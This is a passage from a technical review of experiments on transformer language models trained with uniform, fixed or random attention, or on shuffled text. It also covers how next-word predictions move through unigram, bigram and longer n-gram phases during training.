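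Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network*, used real text but made attention uniform in only one part of the model. They trained translation transformers, whose decoder attends to both the source sentence and the translation so far. To speed up decoding, they replaced attention to the translation so far with a running average, followed by a small network with a gate that can rescale the result. The decoder became more than four times as fast. *Marian* (2018), which describes a translation system, reports trying the method with no apparent loss of quality.

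*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes translation models in which attention within a sentence follows a fixed bell curve over nearby words. Their results are comparable to those of models with ordinary attention.

Like a language model, a translation decoder predicts each word from the words before it. However, the decoder can also draw on the source sentence, which largely determines what the translation should say, whereas a language model has only the preceding words. These decoders still attended selectively to the source sentence, so their success suggests that a model does not need to select among the preceding words when it can find the content elsewhere.

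### Patterns that are the same for every text

The models tested by Xue and colleagues are the closest substitute for ordinary language models. Some are called "uniform" because every layer uses the same type of attention, unlike the hybrid models, which alternate between two types. None of these models gives all words equal weight.

The main models have 24 layers and about 500 million parameters, and each was trained on 15 billion tokens. In the two versions with fixed attention, the queries and keys come from a constant input, either random embeddings or a single passage, and only the values come from the real text. Training still updates the query-key weights, so each head can learn its own attention pattern, such as favoring the previous token.

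Two further versions keep attention dependent on the text but weaken it. In one, every layer computes queries and keys from the tokens' initial embeddings. A head can then attend to "fish" based on the token itself, but not on anything earlier layers have computed about its context. The other replaces the exponential in the softmax with an approximation, $1+s+s^2/2$, that grows much more slowly with the score $s$. If "fish" scores 7 and the other 299 tokens score 0, "fish" gets 79% of the attention under the ordinary formula but only 10% under the approximation.

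| Attention in every layer | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Average accuracy on seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | 22.9% | 51.9% |
| Approximate exponential | 47.9 | 18.5% | 50.2% |
| Queries and keys from initial embeddings | 79.9 | 3.3% | 49.4% |
| Fixed, from one passage | 79.1 | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Fixed, from random embeddings | 84.8 | 1.3% | 48.0% |
| No mixing between positions | 993.5 | 0.0% | 40.0% |

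The seven tests cover reading, science and common sense, and random guessing scores 39.9% on average. The model without mixing between positions did no better than chance, while the models with fixed patterns closed most of the gap between it and the model with ordinary attention. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model without mixing scored 26%, against 46% and 51% for the fixed patterns and 60% for ordinary attention. Choosing an answer that fits the subject of a question probably depends partly on word associations, so the SciQ scores are indirect evidence that the models with fixed attention had learned some of these associations. Scores on several of the other tests are too close to chance to provide much more evidence.

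The results on LAMBADA were the opposite. This benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which is often a name or noun from earlier in the passage. Models with fixed attention patterns got almost none of these words right. Averaging the passage may capture its subject well, but the model also needs to identify the specific word that comes last.

The version that computes queries and keys from initial embeddings is especially relevant to associations because it can select particular words. At "the", for example, it could attend more to "fish" than to "in" in every text. Yet its perplexity was about the same as that of the models with fixed patterns, so selecting words purely by their identity seems to have added little to the model's overall predictions. This version cannot form an ordinary induction head, because the key for "Tolvane" holds no information about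 the "Mira" before it. Much of the advantage of ordinary attention may come from such uses of context. The restricted model may also have done worse because it was harder to train. Xue and colleagues found that its middle layers had very similar attention patterns.

Selection also helps more when the context is longer. Xue and colleagues tested the same models with only the nearest 128 tokens visible and then with up to 2,048. The longer context lowered the loss by 0.61 for ordinary attention but only by 0.23 for the fixed pattern from random embeddings, and the gap between the two models grew from 0.43 to 0.80. The last doubling, from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, lowered the loss by 0.10 for ordinary attention and 0.02 for the fixed pattern. Like the plain averages described earlier, a fixed pattern seems to lose information about individual words in a long text.

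A model of this size with exactly uniform attention would probably do no better than the model with fixed patterns, so a perplexity of around 80 is an optimistic estimate for it. Training could have made the fixed patterns nearly uniform if that had been the best option, but some heads in the upper layers concentrated on a few positions instead. Uniform attention should still achieve a perplexity well below 993.5, because it passes information between positions. The experiment doesn't narrow this range any further, and it doesn't show which associations a model learned, because perplexity combines every kind of prediction.

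The main findings held in smaller models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Two of the restricted versions were also compared with ordinary attention in a larger model.

Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 45 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 27.6 with ordinary attention and 54.9 with the fixed pattern from random embeddings. Their LAMBADA scores were 28.9% and 3.8%. In the other restricted version, a token's attention score depends only on the token itself, not on the token attending to it. This version's perplexity of 67.3 was worse than the fixed pattern's, but its LAMBADA score of 8.1% was better.

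Transformer language models don't need ordinary attention in every layer. When Xue and colleagues alternated ordinary layers with layers that used a fixed attention pattern, the 500-million-parameter models reached perplexities of 38.5 and 39.3, almost the same as with ordinary attention throughout. The fixed-pattern layers still helped by mixing information between tokens, since perplexity was 45.8 when they did no mixing. A few ordinary layers can therefore do most of the selecting, but these results don't show that the token associations formed without selection, because the ordinary layers were learning at the same time.

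### Random mixing and random query-key weights

Dong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with three variants. One has frozen query-key weights, another, called MixiT, has fixed random mixing, and the third has ordinary attention but frozen MLPs. They trained the language models on WikiText or on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using 256 tokens at a time. On WikiText, they report a log perplexity of 2.78 for the standard transformer, 3.07 for the model with frozen query-key weights and 3.73 for MixiT. The table converts these figures to ordinary perplexity.

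| Model | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu | Retrieval | Memorized pairs | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen query-key weights | 22 | 24 | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 42 | 59 | 11% | 67% | 2.18 |
| Frozen MLPs | – | – | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |

These perplexities are not comparable with those of Xue and colleagues, who used different training text and longer contexts. Within the table, freezing the query-key weights raised perplexity only slightly, especially on FineWeb-Edu, while random mixing raised it much more.

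MixiT is a poor approximation of uniform attention, though. Each position gives its own token a weight of about 1 and every other token a small random weight, positive or negative. Dong and colleagues center the random weights so that they cancel out. If "fish", "water" and "net" all make "pond" more likely, uniform attention adds up their contributions, but MixiT adds some and subtracts others. A plain average would therefore probably achieve lower perplexity than MixiT.

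Some information about a text's subject or tone remains after the cancellation. MixiT classified 92.6% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the standard model's 90.6%. Its many heads have different random weights, and its trained MLPs can combine their results. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model can judge sentiment largely from a review's words taken together, while predicting the next word more often requires a specific detail from the context.

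The memorization task measures how many arbitrary associations a model can store. Dong and colleagues generated 262,144 keys and gave each a random value from 1 to 512. Each value takes 9 bits to store. The last column of the table is the total number of bits multiplied by the model's accuracy and divided by its number of trainable parameters. The standard model stored every pair, so its true capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per parameter.

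MixiT and the model with frozen query-key weights stored almost the same number of pairs, although only the second has attention that depends on the input. So the standard model stored more because its query-key weights were also trained, not because its attention varied with the input. Those weights added more capacity than their small number would suggest. Freezing the MLPs reduced storage far more than freezing the query-key weights. Larger versions of MixiT, the frozen query-key model and the standard model all stored every pair. Storing associations evidently does not require learned attention, but learned attention can help a small model store them more efficiently.

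### How frozen weights can still select

The model with frozen query-key weights solved the retrieval task by forming an induction head, even though the matrices that compute its attention scores were random and never changed.

In the earlier example, an induction head has to match a later "Mira" with the position of "Tolvane", where the first head has stored information about the earlier "Mira". Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ the embedding of the token that came before the candidate position. The first head stores $e_b V$ there, where *V* stands for its value and output weights, which can learn. The second head's frozen matrices combine into one random matrix, $R = W_Q W_K^\top$. Apart from scaling, the attention score is

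$$e_a R\,(e_b V)^\top$$

Suppose training makes *V* equal to *R*. The score is then $(e_a R)\cdot(e_b R)$, the dot product of two embeddings multiplied by the same random matrix. If the tokens are the same, this is a squared length, which is always positive. If they differ, it is usually close to zero, because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular. Training therefore makes the head attend to the right position by adapting the stored information to the random matrix, without changing the head's own query-key weights.

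This solution also requires the first head to learn to attend to the previous token, even though its weights are frozen. Dong and colleagues' models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so scores depend on distance, and the embeddings can learn to use that. The trained model may have found a different solution.

Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer with frozen query-key weights, enough heads and an MLP can approximate any continuous function of the preceding tokens if the inputs are bounded. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but training did find such weights in the retrieval experiment. The model's low perplexity therefore doesn't show that language modeling doesn't require selection.

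Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, froze whole parts of a transformer at random values. In a language model with 38 million parameters trained on news, freezing attention, including the value and output weights, raised perplexity from 37.4 to 47.5. Freezing the MLPs raised it to 50.3, and freezing the embeddings raised it to 118.4. When only one part was trained, perplexity was 131.7 for the embeddings, 157.3 for the MLPs and 209.3 for attention.

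The embeddings in this model also serve as the output matrix, so freezing them fixes both how the model represents each word and how it scores the next one. The embeddings' importance is consistent with Im and colleagues' finding that a model's performance drops most when the early word statistics are removed from its output matrix. But the frozen attention still varied with the text, as it did in Dong and colleagues' model, so Bogoychev's experiment did not remove selection either. The result also depends on the task. In his largest translation models, freezing any one of the three parts did only modest damage, and freezing the embeddings was not notably worse than freezing the others.

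### Fixing attention after training has begun

Hassid and colleagues instead fixed the attention patterns of models that had already been trained with ordinary attention. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. Using averaged attention weights in every head lowered scores on six language tasks by 8% on average, but using them in half of the heads usually made little difference. The models that performed best with ordinary attention lost the most.

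The drop in performance also depended on the task. In one model, the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31, while the score for labeling parts of speech stayed at 0.93. Performance fell more on predicting hidden words, the models' original training task, than on the other tasks. Hassid and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were especially well adapted to that task. Classification scores alone would therefore underestimate how much word prediction depends on variable attention.

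Li and colleagues trained language models with 124 million parameters normally for half of the training period, then measured how much each head's attention pattern varied between texts. Many of the least variable heads already spread their attention widely. They replaced the attention weights of the least variable heads with fixed patterns fitted to each head's average, and the rest of the model could adapt during the remaining training.

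| Heads with fixed patterns | Increase in perplexity, 124 million parameters | Increase in perplexity, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The figures for the smaller model are averages over three training runs, while those for the larger one come from a single run. In both models, many heads can work with a pattern that does not depend on the content of the text. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of heads matters. In a separate set of runs, fixing the least variable half of the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, while fixing a random half raised it by 3.6%.

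Fixing the attention in half the heads did little harm partly because the model didn't depend heavily on them. Deleting the same heads entirely raised perplexity by only 3.0%. Even so, fixed mixing was useful for some tasks. Li and colleagues further trained the smaller models to retrieve tokens' partners from 8 pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed answered 54% correctly, while the ordinary model and two models with deleted heads scored between 26% and 29%. The first model's other heads could still select which tokens to attend to, so the result doesn't show that fixed heads can retrieve pairs by themselves.

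The timing of the replacement made little difference as long as enough training remained. Fixing a quarter of the heads at points between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%, but fixing them after training had ended raised it by 8.2%. The larger increase suggests that tests on finished models, like those of Hassid and colleagues, overstate how much a model needs variable attention, because the other weights cannot adjust. Even when Li and colleagues fixed the heads a quarter of the way through, the model had already trained on about 600 million tokens with ordinary attention, and the first associations had probably formed long before then.

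## Models trained without word order

Uniform attention removes most information about word order as well as the ability to select words. Researchers have also tried removing only the order, by scrambling the training text or withholding position information from the model while leaving attention free to learn. If a model learns almost as much from "pond the in fish" as from "fish in the pond", most of what it learns must come from which words occur together.

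The best-known experiment of this kind dates from when masked language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, dominated research on language understanding. These models learn by filling in blanks. Researchers pre-trained them on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on labeled examples of a particular task. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that word co-occurrence explained most of the success of pre-training, which many had attributed to the models learning grammar.

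### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa models with 125 million parameters from scratch on Wikipedia and a collection of books. In the most heavily shuffled version, they reordered each sentence so that no word kept its original position. In milder versions, they first joined some words into runs of two, three or four, then shuffled these runs as if they were single words. All versions kept each sentence's words together, which preserves its bag-of-words statistics.

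Other models served as controls. One was trained on words drawn at random according to their overall frequency, so its text had no useful co-occurrences. Another was trained on normal text but had no position embeddings, the vectors RoBERTa uses to represent each token's position. Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on text in normal order.

| Pre-training | Sentiment | Inference | Question answering | Paraphrase |
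|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 93.8 | 86.1 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled runs of up to four words | 92.5 | 83.8 | 91.7 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled words within sentences | 90.4 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Shuffled words within 512-token blocks | 86.1 | 77.6 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 83.2 | 63.4 | 77.6 | 57.2 |
| Random words | 83.2 | 71.9 | 66.9 | 58.6 |
| None | 82.0 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 56.6 |

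*All figures are percentages of correct answers.*

In the inference task, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in the question task, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The paraphrase task, PAWS, includes pairs that use nearly the same words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from Rome to Oslo" and "flights from Oslo to Rome".

Fine-tuning alone accounts for much of each score, since a model with no pre-training reached 82% on sentiment. Pre-training on shuffled words gave 72% of the benefit of normal pre-training on sentiment and between 83% and 89% on the other three tasks. Pre-training on random words gave much less, so the models learned something useful from which words occur together in sentences.

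The model without position embeddings did badly even though its text had all the normal co-occurrences. One likely reason is specific to filling in blanks. Without positions, every blank has the same mask symbol and the same context, so the model has to make the same prediction for all of them. It also has no information about which words are in the same sentence as a given blank. The poor scores therefore don't show that bag-of-words statistics are useless.

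Fine-tuned scores also don't show how much the shuffled models failed to learn. Without fine-tuning, the model trained on shuffled sentences had a perplexity of 112 when filling in blanks in normal text, compared with 4.6 for the normal model and over 300 for the model trained on random words. Compared with training on random words, training on shuffled sentences reduced loss only about a quarter as much as training on normal text did. Part of the gap between the shuffled and normal models may arise because the shuffled model was unfamiliar with normal sentences.

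### Tests of syntax

Sinha and colleagues also tested for grammatical knowledge with trained probes, which are small networks that learn to extract information from a model's internal vectors. One probe predicted which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. Its accuracy was 87% for the normal model, 79% for the model trained on shuffled words and 80% for the one trained on random words. Random words contain no syntax, so the probe itself must have learned much of the task.

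The models differed much more on a test that needed no extra training. Each model had to choose the correct singular or plural form of a verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The normal model chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 59% for the model trained on shuffled words and 65% for the one trained on random words. Guessing would give 50%.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) later examined the same shuffled model with a much simpler probe, which recovered 9% of the grammatical links between words, compared with 82% for BERT. BERT is not an exact control, because its training also differed in other ways, but 9% is roughly what randomly drawn trees would score on sentences of about 20 words. The higher scores in the original study are therefore probably due in large part to its more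 powerful probe.

### How order gets back in

Shuffling the words of a text can leave some order in it. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The tokens of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, which could teach a model that neighboring positions are related.

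Some neighboring words also stay together by chance. In a fully random shuffle of *n* words, each neighboring pair stays together in its original order with probability 1/*n*. On average, about one pair per sentence survives, which is a fifth of the pairs in a five-word sentence. Sentence length gives a weaker clue, because short sentences tend to contain different words from long ones. Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text they had split into tokens and then shuffled, and the position embeddings still developed some structure. The structure disappeared when they drew words at random from the whole corpus, and some of it returned when they used different sets of words for short and long sentences.

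The researchers tested what the original models had retained by training a simple classifier to judge which of two words in a normal sentence came first, using the models' vectors for those words. The classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the model trained on shuffled words and 50% for the one without position embeddings. This shows that the shuffled model's vectors encoded word positions, but not that the model had learned which word orders are normal in English.

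Word order could also have leaked because Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence. Sentences of equal length could then undergo the same rearrangement, which a model might learn to reverse. This is plausible because *Mission* (2024) found that GPT-2 learns fixed shuffles better than random ones. But when Sinha and colleagues varied the seed, the scores hardly changed on most tasks and rose slightly on PAWS, so this leak probably doesn't explain their results.

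Models can also learn word order from fine-tuning on normal text. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, but still tested on normal sentences, the accuracy of the model pre-trained on shuffled words fell from 90% to 73% on PAWS. The model had evidently learned much of the word order needed for this task during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the inference task fell only from 83% to 80%, which suggests that a model can solve most of that task without using word order. Models pre-trained on normal text also needed fewer labeled examples, especially on PAWS.

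The words of many sentences have only one plausible order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to reconstruct a likely order from a sentence's shuffled words. Shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all the tasks tested, but after reconstruction the loss was small or absent. A model can therefore score well on shuffled input because the original order is easy to guess.

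Ravishankar and colleagues therefore tried harder tasks. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", both names fit the topic equally well, so a model has to use their order to work out who "he" is. On WinoGrande, a large set of such problems, the normal model scored 63% and the model trained on shuffled words scored 56%, where guessing gives 50%. On a reading task with a missing name to fill in, the scores were 74% and 61%. These gaps remained even though fine-tuning used normal text. On two other tasks in the same collection, the average gap was under two points.

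*Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". Neither shuffling the training text nor replacing it with random words made much difference, so the result is weak evidence about where the models' knowledge came from.

### Attention in the shuffled models

Attention could still select words in all of these experiments. In a shuffled sentence about fish, for example, a blank could attend more to "fish" than to "the". Ravishankar and colleagues found that heads in the model trained on shuffled words often attended most to adjacent tokens, even in the first layer. The model's attention had therefore become selective, at least by position.

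The shuffling experiments show that knowing which words occur together in a sentence is very useful, but they do not show that a model could extract this information by averaging all the words equally. Selective attention improved the loss only slightly over uniform attention on Li, Li and Risteski's artificial topic documents, which also had no meaningful word order. Nobody has made the same comparison for shuffled English by training one model with uniform attention and another with ordinary attention on the same text.

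### Nouns, verbs and larger models

Co-occurrence seems to matter more for some words than for others. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025) trained small RoBERTa and GPT-2 models on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children. They either shuffled the words in each sentence or kept its structure and replaced the words around a chosen noun or verb with others of the same grammatical type. For example, "eat your supper" might become "eat your one". They then tested whether the models could identify the right noun or verb in normal sentences.

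In both kinds of model, shuffling the words hurt the learning of verbs more than nouns, while replacing the surrounding words hurt the learning of nouns more. The result for nouns is especially convincing because the models were tested on normal sentences, which should have put those trained on shuffled text at a disadvantage. Learning that "fish" goes with "pond" may therefore depend less on word order than learning how to use "think" or "want".

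Random shuffling makes the comparison harder to interpret for models that predict the next word, because even a model that had learned every association couldn't predict which of the remaining words in a scrambled sentence comes next. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, avoided most of this problem by using one fixed rearrangement for each sentence length, which adds almost no randomness to the text. In small models trained on ten European languages, loss still rose as word order became more irregular, but reversing sentences made little difference. Normal order thus makes text easier to learn, even when the scrambled version contains practically the same information.

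Larger models cope better with fixed rearrangements but not with random ones. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared perplexity on shuffled and normal text:

| Model | Increase with a fixed shuffle | Increase with random shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | 58% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 37% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 22% | 34% |
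| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 17% | 39% |

The gap persists for random shuffles, as one would expect if much of it comes from unpredictability that no model can remove. The gap therefore doesn't measure how many associations the models failed to learn. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama and Qwen models on shuffled text after the models had already learned from normal text, so these results don't show what a large model would learn from unordered text alone.

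### Comparing grammar with a bag-of-words transformer

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, trained a small version of GPT-2, with four layers and four heads per layer, on Wikipedia and books. One variant, BOW, had no position embeddings and used uniform attention, a simple average over the preceding words, in place of the attention weights. This removed selection as well as order, but the researchers tested the model's grammar, not its word associations. A second variant, Window-5, used only the last five words and also ignored their positions.

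Removing only the position embeddings had little effect, presumably because GPT-2, unlike RoBERTa, can infer each token's position from the set of tokens it can attend to. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) links this ability to similarities between the vectors of nearby tokens. Even the averaged model isn't strictly a bag of words, because stacked averages preserve a little word order, and the model can learn bigrams through its residual path, if it kept one.

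Choshen and colleagues tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable and the other contains an error. For example, "Galileo had talked to Bell" is acceptable, but "This car had talked to Bell" is not. A model succeeds on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The researchers treated a model's 67 accuracies as its profile and measured how strongly the profiles of different models correlated. Two models that both average 60% can have very different profiles if they succeed on different kinds of grammar.

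Choshen and colleagues compared the profile of the normal GPT-2 at successive checkpoints with those of the two variants, BOW and Window-5, and of n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. Early in training, the normal model resembled BOW and Window-5 more than the n-gram models. Later the n-gram models matched better, and the normal model came to resemble Window-5 much less than BOW. They conclude that the identity of the preceding words matters more than their order at first, and that the network later learns to use order and longer contexts.

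The variants may also have matched better early on because they are neural networks. A basic n-gram model counts "the fish swims" and "the frog swims" separately, whereas a network with similar embeddings for "fish" and "frog" can apply what it learns about one to the other. In the same study, GPT-2 models of different sizes had profiles that correlated above 0.9 when their perplexity was equal, while a 5-gram model could have the same average accuracy as GPT-2 but a quite different profile. But shared architecture doesn't explain why the n-gram models matched better later, so the growing importance of word order is probably real.

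A model can also get some BLiMP pairs right without using context. One that used only overall word frequencies got every pair right in 7 of the 67 sets and every pair wrong in 8. The early GPT-2 succeeded and failed on many of the same sets, so a preference for common words could explain part of its resemblance to the averaged models.

Similar profiles don't imply similar attention, because a model that selects particular words can make the same grammatical choices as one that averages them. Choshen and colleagues did not examine how evenly the normal model spread its attention at the early checkpoints.

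## How ordinary language models' predictions change early in training

Choshen and colleagues compared GPT-2's grammatical choices with those of simpler models. Other researchers have compared next-word predictions with simple word statistics, which shows more directly what associations a model has learned. They train models in the ordinary way, or use existing ones, and record which statistics the predictions resemble at each checkpoint.

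### Measuring the resemblance

Most of these comparisons use n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous *n* − 1 words. The table shows how the predictions of different n-gram models and a bag-of-words model would differ after "fish in the", again assuming that "pond" and "oven" follow "the" equally often.

| Statistical model | Words it uses | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | None | Common words, such as "the" |
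| Bigram | "the" | Words that often follow "the", with "pond" and "oven" equally likely |
| 4-gram | "fish in the", in that order | Words that followed this exact phrase in the training text |
| Bag-of-words | "fish", "in" and "the", in any order | Words from texts about fish, including some that can't follow "the" |

One measure of resemblance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log_2 \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

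Here $p(w)$ is the statistical model's probability for word *w*, and $q(w)$ is the checkpoint's. *D* is zero if the two agree on every word. In the earlier example, a model with selective attention gave "pond" a probability of 0.92 and "oven" 0.08. The bigram model gives each 0.5, so the divergence is 0.88 bits. Learning to use "fish" improves the prediction but increases its divergence from the bigram model.

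A simpler measure uses only the word that actually came next. Researchers record the log-probability that the checkpoint and the statistical model each gave to that word, then calculate the correlation between the two values over many passages. They can also generate text from the statistical model and measure the checkpoint's loss on it.

Real text contains unigram and bigram patterns, so any model's predictions will come to resemble them to some extent as it improves. A resemblance that peaks and then falls is better evidence of a distinct phase.

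### From single words to short phrases

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs on books and Wikipedia for a million steps. They measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions and the unigram and bigram distributions on 16,000 held-out sequences. All four models' predictions first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it and toward the bigram distribution, and later moved away from the bigram distribution too.

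Matching the unigram distribution also brings a model closer to the bigram distribution, because the two overlap. For the models that read left to right, the average divergence between the two distributions was 3.86 bits. The models kept approaching the bigram distribution after they had begun to move away from the unigram one, which is the evidence for a bigram phase.

The unigram phase made some predictions worse. At first, a model gives every word an equal probability, which is too high for a rare word like "lollipop". As the LSTM learned word frequencies, its probability for "lollipop" fell, even where "lollipop" was the correct answer. Frequency also explained more than 90% of the variation in when the models learned 611 words from a standard list of children's early vocabulary, compared with about 1% for children.

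Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to longer phrases. They trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, saved 222 checkpoints of each, and recorded their predictions for a million tokens of unseen web text. The models resembled the unigram model most at about step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. Their resemblance to the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

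The models' generated text changed in a similar way. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a period. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models mostly produced coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life." The sampling method favored likely tokens, which probably exaggerated the early repetition.

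Chang and colleagues also tested which properties of a token predicted how early a model learned it. The token's frequency explained 76% of the variation, and its 5-gram probability added only 0.1 percentage points. But frequency explained only 27% of the variation in how well the model predicted the token at the end of training, and 5-gram probability added 33 points.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text, and used the counts to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens. They then measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on these sequences at successive checkpoints. A model that predicted from exactly the right counts would have a loss of 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text and 2.04 on the bigram text.

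Loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the unigram text and then on the bigram text. It then rose on both until about step 1,000, which is consistent with the models starting to rely on longer patterns that this text doesn't contain. Different random seeds gave very similar curves.

Loss then fell again, and Belrose and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had learned to infer the statistics of the artificial text while reading it. In early checkpoints of the largest model, loss was about the same throughout a sequence. In later checkpoints, it was lower toward the end, where the model had more preceding text to learn from. For bigram text, this change came after step 8,000. A model can therefore match a simple statistic closely late in training for a different reason than it did early on.

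### Models without attention show the same phases

If these phases depended on attention, models without it should develop differently. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested this with 1,418 checkpoints. Some came from existing Pythia and GPT-2 models. The rest came from 18 new models with 130 to 169 million parameters, of which six used the Pythia transformer design, six used Mamba and six used RWKV. Mamba and RWKV have no attention. Like an LSTM, they carry information forward in a state that they update with each token.

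The researchers tested the models on about 78,000 words in sentences that didn't appear in the training text. The correlation between the models' predictions and those of n-gram models peaked first for the 1-gram model, then the 2-gram model, and so on up to the 5-gram model. This order held in every kind of model, on both training collections and at every size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The new models trained on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onward their predictions correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher, even between different designs.

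Small and large models' predictions came to resemble those of the 5-gram model about equally well, but the large models' predictions diverged more from those of the unigram and bigram models. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may not have enough capacity to replace their simpler predictions. The phases began at different times in different models, and neither the number of steps nor the number of training tokens fully explained the timing.

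The order of learning therefore doesn't depend on attention, and the researchers think it may come mainly from the task of predicting the next word. Mamba and RWKV have no query-key weights, which is good evidence that the slow growth of those weights doesn't explain the phases on its own. But both designs can select words in their own ways, by storing some tokens in their state more strongly than others, so the result isn't evidence that the models learned without selection. The evidence from Mamba and RWKV is also limited to small models trained on about 2 billion tokens.

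### Bigrams are not averages

In the bigram phase, a model predicts each word from only the word before it. A transformer that reads left to right can learn to do this through its residual path alone, so the phase suggests that its first improvements in prediction don't need attention. The phase doesn't show that the model averages its context, because a bigram prediction uses only the last word.

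For BERT, the bigram phase, when its predictions approach the bigram distribution, suggests that attention already favored nearby positions. The blanks that BERT fills in usually contain only a mask symbol, so information about the neighboring words has to arrive through attention, and uniform attention would mix those words with the rest of the text. However, a plain average that includes the neighbors could produce some of the resemblance. Chang and Bergen remark that nothing in the design of BERT or GPT-2 favors adjacent tokens. This is true of BERT, but GPT-2's residual path does favor the current token.

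Evidence for bag-of-words learning has to come from associations with words further back. Belrose and colleagues left these out of their generated text because storing counts for non-adjacent pairs would have taken too much memory, but their theory does cover them. Under their theory, networks first learn averages of single input values, then averages of products of two values, and so on. If each token is a one-hot vector, the product of two values indicates whether one particular token is at one position and another is at a second position. How often "pond" directly follows "fish" and how often it comes three words later are both averages of such products, so the theory gives no reason to expect networks to learn bigrams before longer-range pairs.

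Michaelov and colleagues came closer to measuring bag-of-words learning. They represented words with vectors from fastText, a separate program that learns the vectors from which words occur near each other. They averaged the vectors of all the words in a context and measured how similar the average was to the next word's vector. After "fish in the", the similarity should be higher for "pond" than for "oven". They then tested whether this similarity helped explain the language models' predictions, using a regression that also included the next word's unigram and 5-gram probabilities.

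It began to contribute within the first 10 to 100 steps and continued to do so throughout training. Its contribution grew at the same time as that of word frequency, before the 5-gram probability began to contribute. At the peak of the unigram phase, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, with frequency accounting for most of that. They still explained at least half at the end of training.

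This is the best sign so far that ordinary models learn early which words belong to the same subject, but other explanations are possible. The average includes the current word, so a model that had learned only bigrams would also tend to favor words similar to the average. The regression controlled for unigram and 5-gram probabilities but not separately for bigram probabilities, which the models matched before they matched 5-grams. Similarity also partly reflects word frequency. Its correlation with frequency was almost 0.7 for one set of vectors and about 0.35 for the other, though the two sets gave much closer results after the controls.

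Using an average that gave some context words more weight than others hardly changed the results, so the measure can't show whether a model weights its context words equally.

Embeddings provide weaker evidence. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that embeddings in Pythia and OLMo, another family of models, developed their semantic structure very early. But words can acquire similar embeddings because they follow the same words, as in the interchangeability table that Im and colleagues derived from bigrams alone. Their comparison with Pythia-1.4B's weights included longer-range counts and showed a close match, but it did not cover the model's predictions.

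No published study seems to have directly compared checkpoints' next-word predictions with those of a bag-of-words model. One could adapt the method of Belrose and colleagues to do this, by generating documents that have topics but no word order, as Li, Li and Risteski did, and measuring each checkpoint's loss on them.

### One prediction, several possible circuits

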